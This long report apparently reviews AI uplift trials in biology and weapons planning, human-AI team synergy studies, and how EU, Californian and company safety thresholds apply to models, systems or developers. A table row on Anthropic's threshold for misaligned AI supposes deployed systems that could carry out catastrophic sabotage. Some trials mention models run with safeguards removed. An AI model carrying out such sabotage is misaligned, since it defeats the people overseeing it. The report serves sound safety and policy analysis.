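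How participants used the models was also part of the problem. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that such trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with people's ability to use it. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at cell culture. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique instead of describing it in text.

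### Biology questions on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much greater uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

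The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or about 18% accuracy. Novices with AI were therefore right about three and a half times as often, but still got most answers wrong.

On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30, so the scores don't show that AI made the novices better than experts.

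Models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. Many novices could apparently have done better by submitting a model's answer unchanged, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

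The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That comparison used only 18 questions, and a few participants had found questions from the exam online. It also tests for synergy, which is whether a person and a model together do better than either alone, and that is separate from uplift.

The study's samples were small. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English or film, answered about 200 questions on six of the tests. They alternated between working with and without AI, which helps control for differences in their general ability. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did the longer coding tasks, typically one each. With so few people, the study's results could depend on how the ten who took the six tests happened to use the models.

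For one long virology task, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave all participants the main scientific paper they needed, so the novices without AI had something better than ordinary search. They scored 58.2% and the novices with AI scored 53.4%, which is not a significant difference. The paper may have replaced the help AI would otherwise have given in finding information. But only 15 people did the task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

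### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models from the same three companies and the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why one found large uplift and the other found little or none. The studies differed much more in other ways.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 laboratory novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 people from mostly non-science backgrounds, 47 with science and programming experience |
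| Task | Experiments over eight weeks | Questions and coding, up to 13 hours |
| Alternative | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main measure | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high with AI |

The difference between hands-on work and written answers probably matters most. Someone taking a written test can get full marks by copying a model's answer without understanding it, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues found signs that participants' answers often contained text written by the models. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out what a correct answer describes.

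The result also depends on how success is measured. A test with hundreds of questions can register a small improvement, but the laboratory study counted someone who completed two of the three core tasks the same as someone who gave up in the first week. When Hong and colleagues looked at 22 separate steps, the completion rate was higher among people with AI than among those without it on 21 of them.

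The tasks also required different kinds of help from the models. Models could usually give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often chose the wrong materials for assembling DNA. A model that scores high on written questions may still give bad advice at some stages of a long project.

Limited skill at using AI held people back in both studies, so it can't explain the whole gap. But it may have mattered more in the laboratory, where novices had to recognise when the model's advice was wrong and describe problems that it couldn't see. Participants had four hours of training in using the models before they started.

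The Active Site result is evidence that mid-2025 models didn't greatly increase the number of novices with this much training who could complete these experiments. It doesn't show that the models lacked the knowledge, or that experts would have gained as little. The Scale AI and SecureBio result is evidence that similar models helped novices answer difficult biology questions, but it doesn't show whether those novices could do any of the work in a laboratory. Only that study's scores for models working alone directly measure what the models could do.

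### How developers word the claim

"This model provides uplift" is convenient shorthand when everyone knows who is being helped, with what task, and compared with what alternative. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", which the card explains as meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The phrase attributes the capability to the model, while the explanation specifies the people and the task but not the alternative, so a reader can't tell whether the help is meaningful compared with a search engine, a library or an older model.

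Developers are usually more explicit when they describe trials. Anthropic writes that its earlier trials on weapons planning compared AI with the most accessible alternative, the internet. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan, and that the AI group used Claude with its safeguards removed. In groups that small, one unusually able participant can noticeably change the average. The institute listed no such trials for six other developers.

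Amazon has since run a much larger trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The paper defines uplift relative to public tools such as web search.

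Gupta and colleagues measured the quality of the model's instruction separately from uplift. Experts rated the instruction expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The study counted an improvement as material if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise one. In at least one field, the effects on writing and revising went in opposite directions, so even "planning an attack" was too vague a description of the task.

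The chemical result shows why expert-level instruction and uplift shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. A model may give good instructions and still add little, because its users can't apply them or could have learned as much elsewhere. Nobody carried out the plans, so the trial measured experts' opinions of them, not people's ability to make or use a weapon.

Amazon then retrained the model and updated the filter around it. In a follow-up test, the new system no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. Because Amazon had changed both the weights and the filter, this result applies to the system as a whole and doesn't show how much each change contributed.

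### When the shorthand misleads

The shorthand misleads most when people apply a result to different users. Someone who learns that a model gives novices no uplift in a laboratory may conclude that it is safe to release, although a trained biologist might get more out of the same advice. Experts might also show no uplift because they already succeed without AI, as in the second row of the invented table. Neither result would show that the model lacked the skill.

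The meaning of "compared with the internet" can also change over time. Ordinary web search now includes AI summaries, so both biology studies had to keep the comparison group from seeing them. That group therefore used an internet without AI, which fewer people now use. This is the right comparison for measuring how much AI helps in total, but the older models people can already use are a better baseline for measuring what one new release would add.

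Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, and the virology trial compared it with an older model, Opus 4.6. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card, participants' plans contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. This comparison isolates how much changing the model helped, regardless of how much either model adds to the internet alone.

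Much of the published evidence on the newest models comes from tests without human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three biology tests in which the model predicts experimental results, develops computational methods or works through a simulated laboratory procedure on its own. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) similarly describes benchmark results and tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards. Such tests can show that a model gives better advice than its predecessors, but not how much a novice would gain from that advice.

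Human trials are lacking partly because they take a long time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, while the participants' part of Active Site's trial alone took eight weeks. Four leading models came out during that trial. The METR post therefore proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check what benchmark scores imply for real users. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that cost is fixed, so testing another model in the same trial would add relatively little.

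After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid several of the old mistakes, which is a reason to expect a higher completion rate. But better advice would raise the rate only if novices could recognise it and carry it out.

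## When does a person with an AI do better than either alone?

Researchers measure uplift against what people do without the AI, so a trial can show large uplift even when the AI would have done better alone. In the biology trials, novices using the models often scored lower than the models did on their own. Researchers also have to test the AI alone to find out whether the person added anything.

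### Two benchmarks for a team

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish augmentation from synergy. If *P*, *A* and *T* are the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together,

augmentation = *T* − *P*, and synergy = *T* − max(*P*, *A*).

One experiment used the same design for several tasks. Participants saw an item and the AI's prediction, sometimes with information about how accurate the AI was on items of that kind, and then gave their own answer.

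| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people more with the hotel reviews than with the birds, but they would have done better still by accepting all its answers. With the birds, the AI was as accurate as the one for hotel reviews but less accurate than people working alone, and the team did better than either.

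If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, and the team always picked the right answer when either had it, the team would get 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The real teams scored 19 points lower on the reviews and 5 points lower on the birds.

Augmentation is the more useful measure when the AI can't work alone, for instance because the law requires a doctor to make the decision. If the AI can do the whole job, a team without synergy does worse than its better member.

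### What reviews of the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

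Team performance depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust the AI. Teams also did worse on decisions, such as choosing between diagnoses, than on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image. The average for creative tasks was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it came from only 34 results and could have been due to chance.

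In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. The person and the AI worked on separate parts of the task in only three experiments. The review is therefore strong evidence about the first arrangement but weak evidence about others.

Most of the AI in those experiments wasn't generative. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, drawing 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better member (*g* = −0.35). The two reviews' intervals for synergy overlap, so this isn't good evidence that teams have got worse. Teams that divided the work did better on both comparisons, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

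Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether a team did better than both the person and the AI alone. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models.

### Doctors and patients with chatbots

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts marked the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two points with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

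GPT-4 worked "alone" in the sense that no physician was involved, but the researchers wrote a careful prompt and gave it the whole case, so part of the gap may reflect their skill at prompting. The researchers suggested that the physicians had prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test these explanations.

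Members of the public did worse in a study that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a possible condition and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the same descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

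The physicians' result doesn't hold for all medical work. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to treat patients, where there is often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored over six points higher than those without it, which is augmentation. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so the trial isn't evidence of synergy.

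### How a good answer gets lost

When a person receives a finished answer and decides whether to keep it, a short calculation shows what synergy requires. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that the person overrules, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. The team's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*.

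With the hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, so to improve on its accuracy people had to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they overruled its right ones. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the factor is 19, so someone who overruled just 2% of its right answers would have to correct more than 38% of its wrong ones. As the AI improves, even a careful person can easily make the results less accurate than the AI's answers alone.

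People also accept wrong answers from AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people judged the tone of texts or solved logic problems. Some received AI advice with explanations but couldn't reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Their gains came almost entirely from accepting the AI's answer when it was right. They gained only 21% to 38% of what they could have gained by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

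In a conversation, the person also affects what the AI answers. Bean and colleagues examined 30 conversations and found that the opening message left out important information in 16 of them. In one case, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Even when a model named a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer.

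But people can also contribute information the AI lacks. A patient knows where it hurts, and a programmer may know why a strange line of code has to stay. A test that puts all the relevant information in the AI's prompt removes this advantage, which may be one reason synergy is rare in experiments.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

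Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut the time by 20%. They were free not to use AI, so those who always judged correctly when it would help should not have been slowed down. The result suggests that they misjudged this. They also knew the code well, which left less for AI to add.

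A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Its results point in the opposite direction from the first experiment's, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) considered them unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
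| 10 of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. However, METR thinks the experiment probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

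A survey can't easily fill the gap, because people may misjudge how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR reported that the median respondent in a survey of 349 technical workers thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. But the developers in the first trial had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

One solution is to give everyone an AI and vary which one, so that nobody has to work without AI, the main reason people refuse to take part. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The comparison shows how much the newer model helps the team, but not whether the team does better than the model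 alone.

A company whose programmers work faster may not finish more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that coding agents raised productivity, but that code reviews then took longer and led to more revisions. The extra work for reviewers offset part of the benefit of pairing a programmer with an agent.

### Measuring skill at working with AI

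Some people may be better than others at working with AI. To measure this, Riedl and Weidmann used data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The data include 11,008 answers to 396 questions.

Their method is a form of item response theory, which Bulut used to separate models from scaffolds. Each person has one ability for working alone, *θ*, and another for working with AI, *κ*. In simplified form, the log-odds of a right answer are

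alone: *θ* − *b*; with AI: *κ* + *g* − *b*,

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *g* is the average boost from the AI. Suppose *b* and *g* are both 1. Someone with *θ* = 1 and *κ* = 0 has a 50% chance of a right answer with or without AI. Someone with *θ* = 0 and *κ* = 1 has a 27% chance alone and a 73% chance with AI, so the weaker of the two becomes the stronger.

A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone (*θ*) and one for working with an AI (*κ*), predicted answers left out of the analysis clearly better than a model that gave each person one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34. It was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, so the lower figure may make the abilities look more separate than they are. Even a correlation of 0.79, the top of the interval for that group, would leave 38% of the variation in *κ*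 unexplained by *θ*.

The teams in this experiment did show synergy. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and working with Llama raised it by 16, which puts the teams at roughly 80% and 72%, higher than either member alone. (Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for the gain over the person alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation.) People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't only copying its answers.

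Riedl and Weidmann also had a language model rate how much each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but not detectably better alone. Each person also tended to get better replies on questions where their messages did this more than usual. This doesn't prove that thinking about the AI's knowledge caused the improvement, because a clear and complete message would get a better reply whatever the person was thinking.

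### Does the skill belong to the person, the pair or the interface?

Part of the skill in working with the AI seems to belong to the person. People who did well with the AI on questions it could answer alone also tended to do well with it on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80.

But each person worked with only one model, so the experiment can't show whether someone who is good with GPT-4o would be equally good with Llama. Some of what looks like skill surely wouldn't transfer, because someone who accepts nearly all of an AI's answers will do well with an accurate model and badly with an inaccurate one. In the advice experiment, people differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement.

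The interface also matters. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial that followed up the physicians' disappointing results, using a version of GPT-4 with a system prompt written for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so clinicians using this interface still did not outperform the AI alone.

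An experiment to separate the three would need to have the same people work with several models through several interfaces, like the grids of models and scaffolds. If the same people did best in every combination, the skill would be theirs, but if the ranking of people changed with the model, it would be better to credit particular pairs of person and model.

### Chess teams and the engines that caught up

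In 1998, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out much of his advantage in calculation. On Riedl and Weidmann's questions, AI similarly helped the weakest people most and reduced the variance in ability by nearly 60%.

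In chess, teams of people and computers were for some years stronger than either alone. In 2005, the correspondence player Arno Nickel won two games and drew one against Hydra, then among the strongest chess computers, in a match that lasted months. That year, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to how they used the computers. It was an early sign that skill at working with a computer can matter more than skill at the task.

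The advantage didn't last. Chess programs improved until people could rarely find a better move than the program's first choice, and overruling it became more likely to hurt than to help. The amateurs' method hadn't got worse, but the programs made fewer mistakes for it to correct. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly all top games now end in draws.

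### When a team can have a capability

A team can have a capability if its past results are a good guide to what it will do next. It doesn't need to be an agent with views of its own, as some philosophers think certain groups are. One long-standing pair can meet this condition if its members keep working in the same way. So can a type of team, such as physicians using GPT-4 for diagnosis, even if the physicians never meet each other. A randomised trial supports a claim about a type of team when it includes enough people and the result doesn't depend on a few of them.

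A claim about what a human-AI team can do has to specify how the team works as well as who is in it. The physicians' results changed when the interface changed, and a hospital where the AI decides and a doctor checks its work has a different team from one where the doctor decides and the AI checks. The claim also needs to specify the model version, because a company can replace the model overnight.

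Testers can check separately whether the team deserves the credit by removing each member in turn. In the hotel-review experiment, the team could reliably reach about 69%, but the AI did better without the person, so presenting the result as a joint achievement would be misleading. The bird experiment supports a claim about the team, since neither member could reach 90% alone. That claim would no longer hold if a new model identified 95% of the birds by itself, even though the old team would perform as well as before.

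## Should laws and safety thresholds apply to the model, the system or the developer?

A capability can be attributed to whatever performs the task, such as a human-AI team, but a law also has to name someone who must act. Lawmakers decide what triggers a rule, what testers examine and who has to comply, and these can differ. For example, a law can apply once a model's training uses a certain amount of computing power, call for tests of the model with tools attached, and make a company responsible for running them.

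### Models and systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input what output to produce. Its provider's duties depend mainly on what the system is for, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose AI model, in the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and be built into many systems. A recital, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

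Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties, such as giving information to companies that build the model into their own products (Eduverse, *General-purpose AI models*). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

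The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate of that number is

6 × weights × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. A company can calculate this number before training starts, but it doesn't depend on any prompt, tool or scaffold used with the model.

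The threshold only creates a presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above it can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13*), include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it has access to, and how many businesses and people use it. The Commission can therefore consider a model's tools and its popularity, even though popularity isn't a capability.

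Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" models. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve, even if the level at which a model becomes dangerous stays the same. It also depends on how testers recorded those capabilities. If they tested the leading model with an elaborate scaffold and a rival with a plain one, the comparison has the same problems as a leaderboard that mixes scaffolds.

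The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, left Article 51 unchanged. The Commission can still change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

### When another company changes the model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model if its original provider trains it further, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Harding and Sharadin would call the retrained version a new model. The Commission's approach suits a law better, because a company can't escape its duties by releasing an update.

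An outside company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it can use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. Its duties as a provider cover only the modification.

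A scaffold uses no training compute, so it can't meet this criterion however much it adds to what the system can do. The criterion is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that a scaffold significantly changes capabilities. But the company that built the scaffold could reply that it hadn't modified the model, because the weights are unchanged.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, partly closes this gap. The Act still classifies the model, but signatories whose models have systemic risk agree to test them with scaffolding and tools like those in expected use, and to match the skill of realistic attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. They also agree to update their safety report if the model's use in systems changes materially.

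### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later training by the same developer. The strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

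SB 53 therefore combines a test of the model with a test of the company. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. That clause would protect the developer of a model like the one in the theory-of-mind experiment, where code answered every question. It is less clear how the clause would apply when the model and the scaffold each supply something essential.

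New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Federal rules have advanced less. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't repeal them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes his administration as encouraging AI companies to police themselves. In late November 2026, Anthropic called for federal pauses in AI training and delayed its own next model by six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

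### How companies word their thresholds

Companies set safety thresholds before these laws took effect, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes their frameworks as a foundation for the laws of all three jurisdictions. The table compares wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

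| Company and subject | The threshold, in brief | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical threats ("High") | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | People using the model |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team could do with the model what would otherwise take a world-leading specialist | People using the model |
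| Anthropic, misaligned AI | AI systems have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences | A deployed system |
| Anthropic, automated research, first route | Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | The models |
| Anthropic, automated research, second route | AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | A research organisation |
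| Google DeepMind, machine-learning research | People have used the model to speed up AI development well beyond historical rates | A record of use |
| OpenAI, self-improvement ("Critical"), one route | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A research organisation |

The thresholds for weapons concern uplift, or how much a model helps compared with some alternative, so they need a baseline. OpenAI fixes it at the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each model could fall below the threshold because it adds only a little to the one before, even if together the models have added a great deal.

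The threshold for misaligned AI depends on what people let a system do. The same weights could cross it when a company gives them access to its training code and fall below it when the company removes that access.

### A threshold that an organisation met

In a test of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

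METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

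METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up competitors. The published evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, which may be where AI helps research most.

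Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which a year of normal progress multiplies training compute by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still only triples that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

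Cotra (2026) extends this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as time to think, so tripling the pace of discovery takes more than tripling their work. If work and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, the pace grows with the square root of the work, so tripling it takes about nine times the work. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, puts the speed-up at perhaps tenfold, because new ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimated twelvefold, but this is weak support because programmers in METR's own trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

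On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The day before, it had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, and the company based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress.

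This threshold therefore describes an organisation rather than a model. The faster pace comes from Anthropic's models together with its researchers, computers and internal software. Another company with the same weights but a tenth of the computers would run fewer experiments and probably progress more slowly. The finding resembles an uplift result for a single group of people compared with their own past. METR had no equivalent company working without AI to compare against, so it had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI.

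The distinction affects what Anthropic has to do. Its policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If the company has crossed that threshold but no existing model has, the policy's literal wording leaves it unclear whether the review is required yet. Anthropic has also committed to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the risks are contained, but this commitment applies only if it has a highly capable model or is about to develop one.

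The threshold is also much more precise than the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it by 15 July. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. No existing benchmark could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so it makes sense for safety measures to start before the estimate reaches the threshold.

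### The case for regulating models

Thousands of companies may build products on the same model weights, and testing the model once for a dangerous ability takes less work than testing every product. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for instance, share weights, and much of what testers learn about the abilities of one therefore applies to the other.

Weights are also hard to recall. A company that finds a problem in its chatbot can change the chatbot the same day, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so a rule that applies before release may be the last chance to prevent misuse. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, so a regulator can know who they are.

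Critics reply that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Small models recognised some of the software flaws whose discovery made Mythos Preview famous, and GPT-5 got far better at multiplication when it wrote out more of its reasoning, with no extra training. A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which may transfer much of the ability at a fraction of the cost.

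These are good objections to treating 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as the point where danger begins. They matter less if the threshold is only used to choose which models to examine more closely. The EU's threshold is closer to this second use, because the Commission can add models below it and providers can contest the classification of models above it. California's definition lacks this flexibility, so a dangerous model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would not count as a frontier model.

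### The case for regulating systems

In the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context. A phishing email can read exactly like an ordinary message from a company. The danger comes from the link it contains and who receives it, and a model asked to write the text may have access to neither. An email provider that scans links is better placed to stop the attack than a developer trying to train the model never to write persuasive emails.

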